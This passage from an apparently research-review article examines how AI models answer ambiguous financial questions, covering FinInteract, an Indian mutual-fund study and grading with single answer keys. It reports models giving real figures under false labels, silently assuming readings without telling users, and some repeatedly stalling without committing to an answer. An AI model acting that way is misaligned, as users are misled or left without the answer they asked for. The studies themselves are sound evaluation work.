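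These percentages are based on error labels, and one answer can have several. Three AI models judged each answer, and the researchers kept every error type that any judge named. In one example, a model gave two real percentages but swapped their years, reporting 65% for 2022 and 70% for 2023. Jiang and colleagues describe this as both a period error and a hallucinated comparison. The hallucination count can therefore include answers whose numbers are real.

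The questions seem reasonably clear. Human experts got 85.9% of the multi-year questions right, while the best model got 43.5%. Even if ambiguity caused every expert error, the experts made only about a quarter as many errors as the model. Ambiguity could explain more of the model's errors than that, because experts may share a default reading that a model doesn't know.

The other test covers personal finance. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a study by Saturn, a UK company that sells AI to financial advice firms. Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, and repeated each question five times. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The current models passed 43% of the time on average.

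Invented rules made up 6.1% of the failures. Missing figures, limits or deadlines made up 18.4%, and other kinds of incomplete answer made up 37.1%. The strict pass rule makes the share of inventions look small, because it adds many failures that a more lenient test would have passed. The 6.1% also counts invented rules, not invented figures specifically. Saturn's closest category to a specification mismatch, at 2.3%, is outdated guidance, where a model gives a real rule from an earlier period.

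### Removing information from the question

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of vague questions directly by asking five models 142 factual questions (78 general and 64 specialist) in both a clear and a vague form. They registered their hypotheses in advance. To make each question vague, they removed its subject, so a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

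But they kept the original answer key, so Geronimo's tribe was still the only answer counted as correct. A model that named another chief's tribe would have been marked wrong, even though its answer to the vague question was defensible. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the vague questions. Among the answers they gave, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

Comparing each model's answers to the full and vague versions of the same question gives an estimate of how many errors the missing information caused. The models gave about 245 wrong answers to the vague questions, and in 97 of those cases (40%) the same model had answered the full version correctly. In 20 other cases, a model was wrong on the full version and right on the vague one. Subtracting those 20 from the 97 leaves 77, or about 31% of the wrong answers. Most of the wrong answers would therefore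 probably have been wrong even with the full question, although every question in this set had lost its subject.

The model stated its assumptions or noted missing information in only 5.7% of its answers to vague questions. Nearly all the others were guesses presented as ordinary answers. In a financial example from an XBRL International article, the author asked one vague question about rising revenue and got five different results. The model had guessed which of several revenue concepts to use, and the author concluded that it was not hallucinating.

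Sadi and colleagues also found a serious mistake in their own scoring. Their two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both marked for correctness, but both had been counting requests for clarification as wrong. A later audit fixed this and changed the labels of 247 replies, 238 of which were responses to vague questions.

### Why these shares don't give a general rate

| Source | What it counted | Share of errors |
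|---|---|---|
| Daloopa | Departures from its labeling instructions | 49%, or 37% without Gemini |
| Daloopa | The same, plus period mistakes | About 60% |
| Kim and Huang | Wrong period | 43% |
| Kim and Huang | Wrong period or wrong data series | 59% |
| Sadi and colleagues | Errors linked to missing information | 31% to 40% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Wrong period, in multi-year questions | 5% |
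| Randall, on Saturn | Outdated guidance | 2.3% |

The estimates range from about 2% to 60%, and much of the variation comes from how researchers chose questions and defined categories. Kim and Huang tried to remove ambiguity from every question, while Sadi and colleagues added it to every question. Neither set resembles a sample of what people ask chatbots. The totals also differ because Saturn counted incomplete answers as failures, Daloopa counted rounding differences, and grading against a single reference answer can mark correct answers wrong.

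The high figures also include mistakes with causes other than an ambiguous question. Daloopa's error class probably contains fabrications, and many of Kim and Huang's period mistakes came from labels in a database. The results suggest that real figures with the wrong definition or period are common among recorded errors, and that they can outnumber invented ones when the model has the right document. The results don't support a more precise estimate for chatbots in general.

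A better estimate would start with questions from real users. For each wrong answer, researchers would calculate the figure under every admissible reading and check whether any result matched the model's answer. None of the studies in the table did this.

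## FinInteract: financial questions with two correct answers

FinInteract, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in September 2026, makes part of this check possible. For each of its 173 questions, they took two answers from company filings, one for the default reading and one for the intended reading. They could then grade a model's reply against both answers and see whether a figure marked wrong under one reading was correct under the other. However, the questions don't come from real users, and some of the paired readings are odd.

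The set covers 61 companies, with 53 questions in English and 120 in Chinese. Most of the questions fall into two of the five categories of ambiguity.

| Category | Questions | Example | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 94 | Meta's operating income | $46.75 billion (whole company) | $62.87 billion (one segment) |
| Metric definition | 63 | Growth in Workday's operating income | 126.8% (GAAP) | 26% (non-GAAP) |
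| Recognition policy | 9 | General Electric's revenue | $67.95 billion (all revenue) | $26.79 billion (one part) |
| Period | 7 | – | – | – |
| Filing version | 0 | – | – | – |

The Workday pair is convincing because both growth rates are in common use and a reader who gets the wrong one will badly misjudge the company. Many of the Chinese questions are similar, because listed companies in China report net profit attributable to the parent company's shareholders both with and without one-off items. But all 120 Chinese questions come from three types of passage, so they test a narrow range of confusions.

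### Meta's profit and General Electric's revenue

The main example in FinInteract is the question "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" Meta (2024) reported $46,751 million for 2023, the sum of a $62,871 million profit in Family of Apps, the segment that includes Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and a $16,120 million loss in Reality Labs, which makes virtual reality products. FinInteract treats the company total as the intended answer and the Family of Apps profit as the default.

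Most readers would probably expect the reverse, because a question about a company's operating income normally means the whole company. Meta also puts the $46,751 million in the table at the top of its results and the segment figures near the end. If a model said Meta's operating income was $62.87 billion, the statement would be false, because that figure is one segment's profit. In this report's terms, the error is a mislabel rather than a silent reading.

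The question also lacks a year. The rules for writing FinInteract questions ban dates, but the grader counts a figure for the wrong fiscal year as an error. Meta's operating income for 2022 was $28,944 million, so a model could pick the right entity and still fail by using the wrong year. None of the 173 questions specifies a year, although only seven carry the period label.

The General Electric pair is weaker still. The company, now called GE Aerospace, reported total revenue of $67.954 billion in its annual report for 2023 (GE Aerospace, 2024). The $26.79 billion covers only revenue that it recognized at a single point in time, such as when it delivered a standard engine or a spare part. It leaves out revenue recognized as work progresses on customized equipment and long service contracts. Hardly anyone who asks for General Electric's revenue wants only the point-in-time portion. Wang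 and colleagues audited their nine recognition questions and found that most rely on this split. One pairs revenue with a cash flow figure, which isn't revenue under any definition.

General Electric's 2023 revenue would make a good ambiguous question, but FinInteract doesn't use it. The company spun off its energy business as GE Vernova in April 2024 and removed that business from its earlier figures. GE Aerospace (2025) therefore reports 2023 revenue as $35,348 million, about half the original figure. Both figures are official totals for the same year. They differ by filing version, a category of ambiguity for which FinInteract has no questions.

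### How the questions were made

GPT-5 wrote the questions. Given a passage from a filing and a category of ambiguity, it produced a question, its two answers and a hidden "context" that identifies the intended reading without giving the answer. For Meta, the context specified consolidated results under US GAAP for the year ended December 31, 2023. Fourteen automated checks then rejected faulty items, such as those whose context contained the answer or whose two answers were too close for the grader to tell apart.

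Wang and colleagues then had GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini each try every question five times without the context. They dropped any question for which at least two of the ten attempts produced both the intended interpretation and the intended answer.

Two finance professionals reviewed a sample of 60 questions and rejected one. They checked, among other things, that both answers were correct and that a non-expert could plausibly hold the default reading. A reading can be plausible without being the one most people would choose.

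In the full version of the test, a model has ten rounds in which to search the filings, question a simulated user, or answer. GPT-5 plays the user, sees the hidden context and may reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The format comes from *InteractComp* (2025), an earlier benchmark of ambiguous search questions. *InteractComp* restricts replies to stop models from getting everything they need through one open-ended request, so a model has to propose a specific reading and see whether the user confirms it.

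Finding the intended reading can take several questions, because each yes-or-no reply can at best halve the number of remaining readings. Forty-five of the FinInteract questions have twelve plausible readings by the researchers' count, so a model needs up to four replies to be sure of the right one. The question about Meta has three by the same count (the company and its two segments), not including any ambiguity about the year.

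### The same answers under two answer keys

Wang and colleagues first let models search without asking any questions. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matched the default answer on 37.0% of the questions (64) and the intended answer on 12.1% (21). Both scores come from the same outputs, graded against different answer keys. The researchers call this the "single-gold illusion". If a benchmark had used the default as its only reference answer, GPT-4o's score would have been 3.1 times what it earned on the intended reading.

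Single-answer grading can also mislead in the opposite direction. An evaluator who had only the intended answers would have marked 152 of GPT-4o's replies wrong, but 64 of them (42%) matched the default answer from the filing. Some of those 64 would still be false statements, as in the Meta example.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. GPT-5 matched 18 default answers and 11 intended ones, a ratio of only 1.6. GPT-5-mini matched no answers of either kind, because it kept asking for details even when it had no way to reach the user. The ratio of 3.1 is the largest among three models.

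It also assumes that a conventional benchmark would have used the default answers. As a test, five annotators read each question and passage without the hidden context and wrote down the answer they would treat as correct. They chose the default answer 66% of the time and the intended answer 34%.

The annotators agreed unanimously on 93% of the items, so the answer they expected depended mostly on the question rather than the annotator. On roughly a third of the questions, nearly everyone expected the "intended" answer. A conventional answer key would therefore use the intended answer for some questions and the other answer for the rest. If GPT-4o's matches were spread evenly across both groups of questions, it would have scored about 28% on such a key, or 2.4 times its score on the intended reading. The true ratio could be higher, since GPT-4o may share the annotators' expectations about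 which figure a question means.

The annotators noticed a second defensible answer in fewer than 8% of cases. This is probably the more useful result for benchmark writers, because it shows how easily a careful person can write a reference answer without seeing that the question has another.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem outside finance with 200 ambiguous general-knowledge questions from AmbigQA. GPT-4o gave the designated answer 39.0% of the time, but 84.0% of its replies were correct under some accepted reading. So about three quarters of the replies that a strict answer key would mark wrong were valid answers to another version of the question. For the other two models, the shares were 60% and 64%. This comparison avoids the problem of odd defaults because it credits every accepted reading, but it can't give a rate for ordinary questions because these were all ambiguous.

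### Asking for the definition and being told it

The researchers then compared three conditions: search alone, search with the option of asking the user, and a version that supplied the hidden context and a passage containing both figures. All scores below are measured against the intended answer.

| Model | Questions | Search only | Search and asking | Told the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 173 | 35.8% | 28.9% | 91.9% |
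| GPT-5 | 173 | 6.4% | 20.2% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 173 | 28.3% | 11.6% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | 173 | 12.1% | 4.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 173 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 46.0% | 44.0% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 50 | 40.0% | 40.0% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 50 | 38.0% | 34.0% | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 50 | 40.0% | 32.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 50 | 36.0% | 30.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 6.0% | 30.0% | – |
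| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50 | 28.0% | 24.0% | – |

When told which reading was intended, all five models in the full runs answered at least 90% of the questions correctly. They could find the right number in the passage and copy it. When they weren't told the reading but could ask the user, no model in the full runs scored above 28.9%, and the best in the 50-question pilot reached 44.0%.

The option of asking raised the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash a lot, but it lowered the scores of most other models in the table. The small differences in the pilot mean little. Claude Sonnet 5's drop from 46.0% to 44.0%, for example, is a difference of one question.

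In the asking condition, most failures occurred because the model didn't give a figure. GPT-4o asked about almost every question, 4.7 times on average. In 87% of its errors it refused to commit to a figure, for example by requesting the exact period again after the user had already replied. GPT-5-mini gave a figure in only one of its 173 attempts. It mostly asked open-ended questions that the simulated user couldn't answer with a yes or no, or it ran out of rounds. Even when the simulated user could answer open questions, GPT-5-mini got none of 50 right. Its 0% score doesn't measure how often it invents figures or confuses definitions, because it gave almost no figures.

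When models had to ask the user four questions before answering, GPT-5's score fell from 20.2% to 1.5% and GPT-4o's from 4.6% to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models using their rounds on questions of little value.

The models' questions usually touched on the right kind of ambiguity. GPT-5 mentioned the right category in 86% of cases, but only 6% of its first questions focused on it. The researchers take this as imprecision, because models tended to ask about the period first. That seems sensible, since none of FinInteract's questions gives a year.

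The value of asking also depends on how often the model would guess correctly without it. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to ask about the relevant category every time, and tested it on 40 questions of each main type. Its accuracy on metric definitions rose from 15% to 60%. On entities it fell from 32.5% to 22.5%, because the untrained model often picked the right entity without help and the extra exchange turned some of those correct answers into wrong ones. Letting the untrained model decide when to ask recovered most of the loss on entities, but lost more than half of the gain on metrics.

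On the same 50 pilot questions, GPT-5's score rose from 34.0% to 46.0% when it used a checklist, but was 10.0% when it was required to always ask. With the checklist, it marked each possible ambiguity (entity, period, metric, basis and filing version) as settled or unknown, asked about the unknown ones, and answered only when it had settled them all.

That gain amounts to six questions, and the researchers didn't test which part of the procedure produced it. Naming the categories may have helped, but so may the rule about when to answer, since failing to commit to an answer was a common problem. The choice of simulated user also matters at this scale. Accuracy on a 50-question sample was 34%, 28% and 26% with three different versions.

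Instead of asking questions, a model could give the figure for every reading, such as "$46.75 billion for the whole company, $62.87 billion for Family of Apps." Wang and colleagues list a mode like this among their test conditions but report no score for it. The comparison would have been useful because a labeled answer gives the user what they need in one turn and avoids the long exchanges in which models went wrong.

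### How much the choice of questions explains

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering out questions the models could answer without context lowers the scores of GPT-5 and its relatives when they answer from memory. But the filter removed very few questions. In the main construction run, GPT-5 found a usable ambiguity in 11.5% of 1,127 passages, or about 130, and the filter rejected about two of those. GPT-5 scored 0.6% from memory on the final set. Putting the rejected questions back and counting them all as correct would raise that to about 2%.

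The earlier step, in which GPT-5 chose which reading to call "intended", matters much more. Its instructions said that the question must be impossible to answer correctly without the hidden context, so the benchmark's design penalizes a model for taking the natural reading. The low scores without the context and the gap between the default and intended scores are both partly a result of that design.

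The passages in the search condition contained both figures, so choosing between them at random would score about 50%. No model scored that high with search alone, partly because models sometimes gave neither figure and partly because they tended to give the default. When GPT-4o's answer matched one of the two figures, it was the default three times out of four.

Two finance-literate annotators had the same trouble. They saw both figures for each of 50 questions and could ask one yes-or-no question before answering. They got 30.0% right, which is also below the 50% expected from guessing. It's slightly below the 34% that five annotators in the earlier study reached without asking questions, although the two studies used different samples. On the Chinese questions, the two annotators gave the default answer 72.2% of the time even though they could ask. The intended readings seem to be ones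 that experts wouldn't think of first.

The human score is a poor baseline for comparing models with people. People were allowed one question, while the models had ten rounds. The human sample was also 64% English, compared with 31% of the full set, and people got 34.4% of the English questions right but only 22.2% of the Chinese ones. Weighting those scores to match the full set gives about 26%, which would put people just behind Qwen3.5-35B instead of just ahead of it.

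The pilot scores are hard to compare with those from the full runs. GPT-5 scored 34.0% on the sample used to test the checklist and 20.2% on all 173 questions, so that sample was probably easier. The claim that no model asks about recognition policy rests on nine questions, most of which the researchers consider flawed. A model that ignores the distinction in the General Electric example is behaving sensibly.

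These problems limit what we can conclude from the low scores, but they don't explain the rise to over 90% when models learned which reading was intended. Both scores come from the same 173 questions, including the odd ones, so the choice of questions can't account for the rise. It shows that the models could nearly always give the right figure when they had the passage and knew which definition and year applied. Likewise, GPT-4o's 25-point difference between the two answer keys is real for this set, even if the ratio of 3.1 wouldn't hold for another.

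FinInteract can't show how often a model should ask for clarification in practice, because every question in it is deliberately ambiguous. A model that treated all questions as ambiguous would not be penalized, but it would annoy a user who had asked for "Meta's consolidated GAAP operating income for 2023". Wang and colleagues say the most important addition would be matched questions that are already clear, or whose answer is the same under every reading.

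## Indian mutual funds: correct figures for the wrong question

Yadav and colleagues tested clear and ambiguous versions of the same questions in an October 2026 study of Indian mutual funds. They also varied the data supplied with each question, which helps show where a wrong reading comes from. They use the term "frame collapse" for when a model settles on one reading of an incomplete question without checking it or telling the user.

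Mutual funds pool investors' money to buy assets such as shares and bonds. They suit this kind of test because Indian regulations define each version of a fund, daily prices are public, and tax law determines what an investor owes on a sale. In two of their three experiments, the researchers computed the reference answers from the prices and the law. FinInteract, by contrast, used GPT-5 to choose the readings.

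### Five returns for one fund

The question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" has at least five correct answers. The returns below are all for periods ending September 30, 2026, after the fund's expenses but before tax.

| Plan and option | How the investor put money in | Period | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, Growth | One lump sum | 3 years | 13.97% |
| Direct, Growth | One lump sum | 3 years | 14.72% |
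| Regular, payout | One lump sum | 3 years | 15.12% |
| Direct, Growth | Rs 5,000 a month | 5 years | 13.66% |
| Direct, Growth | One lump sum | 5 years | 15.67% |

The first two rows differ only in the plan. Investors buy a Direct plan without a distributor and a Regular plan through one, and the Regular plan's fees include the distributor's commission. According to *Direct Plan*, a guide from the Association of Mutual Funds in India (AMFI), both plans have the same portfolio and manager. Because their fees differ, the plans have separate net asset values (NAVs), the daily prices at which investors buy and sell units. On an investment of Rs 1 million, the gap between the two plans is about Rs 29,300 over three years.

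The third row is the return for an investor in the payout option, which distributes some money along the way, while the Growth option keeps all gains in the fund. The payout investor has the higher return but ends up with less money, Rs 144.1 per Rs 100 invested, including the payouts, compared with Rs 147.9 under Growth. This can happen because the 15.12% is an XIRR, an annualized return on dated cash flows, which gives more weight to periods when more money is in the fund. The fund must have done better early on, before the payouts had taken much money out.

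The same effect explains the last two rows. A systematic investment plan (SIP) invests a fixed amount every month, which means much of the money goes in late. The two five-year figures differ by two percentage points because the fund returned about 17% a year in the first two years and 14.72% a year in the last three.

Not every figure calculated from the prices is a valid reading. Treating the payout option's NAV as if it were the Growth NAV gives a return of 3.62%, which is wrong because the NAV drops after each payout and the calculation counts that drop as a loss.

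### A change in assets reported as an inflow

The first experiment tested what models do with ambiguous data. Yadav and colleagues wrote 22 questions, each in one precise and two vague wordings, and gave them to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B. Some questions came with no data, some with a "thin" record that held one figure under a vague field name, and some with every candidate figure, clearly labeled. The data appeared as the output of a lookup tool.

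For 14 of the questions, the figure in the thin record was not the one the question asked for. The three models answered these questions wrongly 96 times out of 126 (76%) with the thin record, compared with 7 out of 126 (6%) with the labeled figures.

One question was about the month's net inflow into equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The thin record contained the category "Equity" and a "growth" field with the value 84955. GPT-4.1 gave the net inflow as Rs 84,955 crore (about Rs 850 billion). But the field held the change in the funds' total assets, which also includes gains and losses on their investments.

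The actual net inflow for August was Rs 29,329 crore. Outlook Money's *Amfi Data August 2026* (2026) and Business Standard's *Where are MF Investors putting money?* (2026) both give this figure. GPT-4.1's answer was 2.9 times as large. The difference of Rs 55,626 crore would mostly be the rise in the value of the funds' investments, which GPT-4.1's answer counted as new money from investors.

The same mistake for the whole industry would have had a similar effect that month. Total assets rose by Rs 132,231 crore, according to figures in Outlook Money, while the net inflow was Rs 41,354 crore. In a month when markets fall, the mistake could even make an inflow look like an outflow, because assets can shrink while investors are still adding money.

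A person who saw only the record couldn't have known what "growth" meant either. It could have meant the rise in the inflow itself, from Rs 24,697 crore in July to Rs 29,329 crore in August. Published figures for August also need careful labels. Business Standard reports a net outflow of Rs 8,711 crore from debt funds, which invest in bonds and similar assets, while Outlook Money reports Rs 8,127 crore. The second figure covers only open-ended funds, which may explain the difference, but neither article says so.

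### Clear questions with unclear data

GPT-4.1's answer was a mislabel. Of the 42 answers to the precisely worded questions, 26 were wrong, and all 26 were mislabels. The vague wordings produced 70 wrong answers out of 84, which the researchers' AI coder divided into 18 mislabels and 52 silent readings. A precise question leaves little room for another reading, so a model that answers it with the wrong figure usually says something false.

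Precise wording therefore helped somewhat, but models still got 62% of those questions wrong. The ambiguity in these cases was in the data. Yadav and colleagues also rewrote the questions to name the field the answer needed. Across all data conditions, this reduced wrong answers from 131 to 130 out of 558.

Mislabeling a figure can reverse a conclusion. One question was whether funds that invest in large companies had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of fifty large Indian companies. The thin record gave a return of 7.6%, which was for the price version of the index and excluded dividends. The funds had returned 8.2%, and all nine answers were that they had beaten the index. But the total-return version, which reinvests dividends, had returned 8.9%. Three of the nine answers were false because they gave 7.6% as the total-return figure.

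India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has required funds to use the total-return version as their benchmark since 2018. Before that, most funds other than debt funds used the price version, according to SEBI's *Benchmarking of Scheme’s performance to Total Return Index* (2018).

The test made these errors easy to make. For the 14 questions, the thin record didn't contain the right figure, so a model could do well only by pointing out the problem, asking the user or declining to use the number. The prompt also told models to use any data provided, although removing that instruction did not reduce mislabels. A field called "growth" should have prompted some doubt, even though it is fairly reasonable to assume that a lookup tool has returned what the user asked for. Only one of the 162 usable answers with thin data asked the user a question.

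Yadav and colleagues repeated the test on five more models, with three attempts at each question.

| Model | Wrong (of 126) | Flagged the problem or asked (of 126) | Mislabels on precise questions (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 88 | 10 |
| The three original models together | 96 | 18 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 12 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 106 | 16 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 | 12 | 34 |
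| Mistral Nemo 12B | 113 | 4 | 35 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than the rest because it usually detected that the record did not contain enough information to answer the question. It still mislabeled the figure in about a quarter of its answers to precise questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is also recent but did no better than the three original models, so progress on this problem has been uneven.

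### When better field names helped

The labeled data had clearer names and also included the right figure, so either difference could explain the drop from 96 wrong answers to 7. To separate the two, the researchers gave three small models the same single records with accurate field names. For example, "growth" became "aum_change_cr", short for the change in assets under management in crore.

| What the record held | Questions | Mislabels with vague names | Mislabels with accurate names |
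|---|---|---|---|
| A different company, fund, plan or method | 6 | 42 of 54 | 10 of 54 |
| A close relative of the requested measure | 8 | 59 of 72 | 57 of 72 |

Accurate names helped a lot when the record was about a different subject, but made almost no difference when it held a similar measure, such as a change in assets instead of a net inflow. In the net inflow example, mislabels rose from six out of nine to all nine.

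One explanation is that a small model can easily detect that two company names differ but doesn't check whether a change in assets is the same as an inflow. The user has already named the number, and the model keeps that name. Kim and Huang saw a milder version of this problem in a much stronger agent. Nine of the 46 errors by their most accurate agent came from choosing a similar but incorrect series, sometimes a component instead of the total.

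The split between the two kinds of record is tentative because it rests on 14 questions and three small models, and the researchers made it after seeing the results. They also departed from their study plan by adding the name of the company or plan to the records, so the field names may not explain all of the improvement in the first row. Over all 14 questions, the fall in mislabels on precise wording (from 101 to 67 of 126) was not statistically significant when they compared results question by question.

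### Direct or Regular first

The second experiment used eleven current models and real prices for ten funds. Some questions were about a fund's three-year return, with or without naming the plan. Others were about the return of someone who had been investing since 2021, with or without specifying whether the money went in monthly or all at once. The models either received a table of net asset values (NAVs) or fetched them with tools.

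Most models could do the calculations. When the question specified the plan and the investment method, GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered every question correctly, and most of the others got between 75% and 99% right. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest score, 13% with tools.

When the question left one of these details open, the models used one interpretation without stating it in 149 of 713 answers (21%). Five of the eleven models gave 140 of those 149 answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave none.

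Those two models' perfect records need some caution, because the same two models also classified all the models' answers. The 713 include only answers on which both agreed. If every disagreement counted as an answer that silently chose one reading, the rate on questions with tools could be as high as 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, a model from outside the test reread 160 of these two models' answers and found none that had done so.

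Eighty-one of the silent answers concerned how the user had invested, and all of them assumed a single lump sum. But the users had written that they "have been investing" since 2021, which suggests repeated payments. In HDFC Flexi Cap's Direct plan, for example, an investor putting in Rs 5,000 a month for five years earned 13.66% a year. Applying the lump-sum return of 15.67% to those payments would overstate the final balance by about Rs 21,000, or 5%.

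When models showed both plans, the order of the columns in the data largely determined which came first. The plan in the first column came first in 130 of 145 answers. Yadav and colleagues asked the same questions with the columns swapped, and the plan shown first changed in 61 of 84 matched pairs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed the column order only partly, because it also tended to put Direct first.

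This is a much smaller problem than a mislabel. Both figures appeared with correct labels, one of them had to come first, and the researchers didn't test whether the order affects readers. But xAI's Grok 4.7 apparently turned the column order into a claim about the funds. It called Regular "the standard plan" in eight of the ten answers where it listed that plan first, and in none where it listed Regular second.

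The order could also distort an evaluation, because a grader that takes the first percentage in each reply as the answer would give the same model different scores depending on how the table was arranged. Allowing a margin of error would not reliably fix this. Yadav and colleagues allowed an error of 5%, which is 0.74 points for HDFC Flexi Cap's Direct return, and the Regular return is only 0.75 points lower. They therefore scored the choice of plan by the label in the answer rather than the number.

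### Two investors selling their funds

In the third experiment, an AI agent had to work out what an investor would receive or owe after selling a fund. It had tools to look up the investor's profile, holdings and prices. In both cases, the answer depended on a fact in the profile that the user's question didn't mention.

The first investor, a non-resident Indian for tax purposes, had put Rs 500,000 into a debt fund now worth Rs 552,835. For a non-resident, the fund must withhold 30% of the gain plus a 4% levy on that tax, or 31.2% in total. The gain is Rs 52,835, so the fund withholds Rs 16,484 and the investor receives Rs 536,350 after rounding. An agent that assumes the investor is a resident will say Rs 552,835.

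The second investor was a resident with a gain of Rs 266,118 on an equity fund. India exempts the first Rs 125,000 of such gains each tax year, but this investor had already used Rs 60,000 of the exemption on other shares. Before July 23, 2024, the exemption was smaller and the rate was lower.

| | Correct | Earlier gains ignored | Old tax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Rs 266,118 | Rs 266,118 | Rs 266,118 |
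| Exemption left | Rs 65,000 | Rs 125,000 | Rs 40,000 |
| Taxable gain | Rs 201,118 | Rs 141,118 | Rs 226,118 |
| Rate | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Tax, including the 4% levy | Rs 26,145 | Rs 18,345 | Rs 23,516 |

Each of these wrong answers is the correct amount for a different investor or an earlier sale, but someone who saw only the final number could easily think it was made up.

Yadav and colleagues mainly studied Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 because both had failed in earlier trials. Gemini looked up the decisive fact in 2 of 10 runs without help, and in 1 of 10 when a tool's description mentioned the fact. When a tool or a one-line checklist required the fact, Gemini looked it up in all 10 runs, and it answered both cases correctly whenever the requirement named that fact.

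The agent sometimes looked up a fact and then didn't use it. In one set of 15 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro always found that the investor was a non-resident, but 14 times it repeated a figure from a calculation tool that assumed a resident investor. The researchers had deliberately built the tool without a residency setting. As in the first experiment, the model passed on a tool's number without checking that it fitted the question.

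GPT-4.1 looked up the relevant facts in all 10 runs with a checklist but gave no correct answers. In the non-resident case, it could state the 30% rate when asked, but it left the tax out of the payment unless the user explicitly asked for the amount after tax. In the other case, it applied the old tax rule, probably because its training data ended before the rule changed. Adding the current rule to the prompt fixed this in all five runs.

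GPT-4.1's answer to the non-resident failed, but it is not clearly wrong. It gave Rs 552,835, which is the value of the investor's units, and "how much will I get?" could mean the amount before tax. The experiment scored only the figure, so an answer that gave this amount and labeled it as before tax would also have failed. Using the old tax rule can't be defended this way, because no competent reader would apply it to a 2026 sale.

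When the researchers removed residency from the profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that this information was missing. Assuming residency is sensible for most people with Indian funds, but the agent should tell the user that it has made this assumption.

Newer models didn't have these problems. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the missing fact without prompting and answered correctly in all 20 of their runs (10 each), and the older Gemini 3.5 Flash looked it up in all 10 of its runs. Twenty successes on two cases don't rule out occasional failures, and the researchers estimate that the failure rate on these cases could still be as high as 16%.

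### Where the reading comes from

Yadav and colleagues offer one explanation for all three experiments. A model interprets a question using whatever is in its context (the text, data and tool results it has received), and it fills any gaps with defaults. It gives a single figure as the answer, puts the first column first, and treats an investor of unknown residency as a resident. The researchers formed this account after seeing the results, so the experiments illustrate it but don't test it independently.

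This explanation fits cases where a model silently picks one reading of a term better than cases where it mislabels a figure. When GPT-4.1 reported a net inflow of Rs 84,955 crore, it took the number from the data but the term "net inflow" from the user's question. The small models kept the user's term even when the field name contradicted it. A fuller explanation would say that models take figures from the data but often take their meaning from the question.

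The account also cannot by itself explain why a model ignores facts it has just looked up, and it makes no prediction in advance when an agent chooses what to look up. In the second experiment, models that had fetched prices for only one plan failed to mention the choice of plan in 44 of 65 answers, compared with 4 of 80 when they had fetched both. This is weaker evidence that the data determined the reading than it appears, because three models that never fetched both plans account for 38 of the 44. The four models that sometimes fetched one plan and sometimes both failed to mention the choice in 6 of 23 answers after fetching one and 1 of 43 after fetching both, and GLM-5.3 produced five of those six.

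Gemini 3.8 Flash's performance varied widely by task. It found the missing tax fact every time, but it mislabeled 27 of 42 figures in the first experiment and assumed a lump sum, without saying so, in 8 of 13 answers about how the user had invested. The experiments differed in format, scoring and the information available to the models, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 took part only in the second experiment, so its good result there isn't evidence of how it would treat a vaguely named field.

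The first experiment's scoring is probably somewhat harsh. The coding rules counted an answer as wrong if it correctly named what the figure measured but didn't mention the alternative. A model that answered a vague question about equity funds with "assets rose by Rs 84,955 crore" would have failed, although it correctly described the figure as a rise in assets. This affects the vague questions most. The 26 mislabels on precise questions are more clearly errors, because those answers gave the figure a specific false name.

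An AI model also did all the coding for that experiment. A person with financial training recoded 50 answers without seeing the original codes and largely agreed about which were wrong. The division into mislabels and silent readings is less certain. A second AI coder reclassified 10 of 15 silent readings as mislabels, though the human coder kept all 15.

None of these percentages estimates how often people get such answers in practice. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, used illustrative figures for individual funds in the first experiment, and chose the two main agents in the third because they had failed before. They also didn't measure how often real investors leave out their plan, payment pattern or tax status. The results may differ in other countries because models may know the products and tax rules of some markets better than others.

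## Derived ratios: benchmarks that write the formula into the question

Companies report profit and equity, but someone has to calculate return on equity, and accounting standards usually don't specify the formula. Suppose a company earns $120 million in a year when its shareholders' equity grows from $800 million to $1,000 million. Its return on equity is net income divided by equity, but the equity could be the opening, closing or average figure.

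| Equity used | Calculation | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 120 ÷ 800 | 15.0% |
| Average | 120 ÷ 900 | 13.3% |
| Closing | 120 ÷ 1,000 | 12.0% |

A competent analyst could defend any of these. The choice matters more when equity grows quickly. Here equity grew by 25%, so the opening version is 25% higher than the closing one. For a company whose equity barely changed, all three would be nearly the same. The percentages may not appear in the company's accounts, so a grader who searched the accounts for "12.0%" could easily conclude that a model had made it up.

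In the earnings release that Bing summarized, Gap Inc. dealt with this problem by defining free cash flow right beside the number. Gap's formula is net cash from operating activities minus purchases of property and equipment. Its operations used $112 million and it spent $577 million on property and equipment, so its free cash flow was −$689 million. Nvidia also subtracts certain principal payments, so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Gap warns in the release that other companies may calculate measures with similar names differently.

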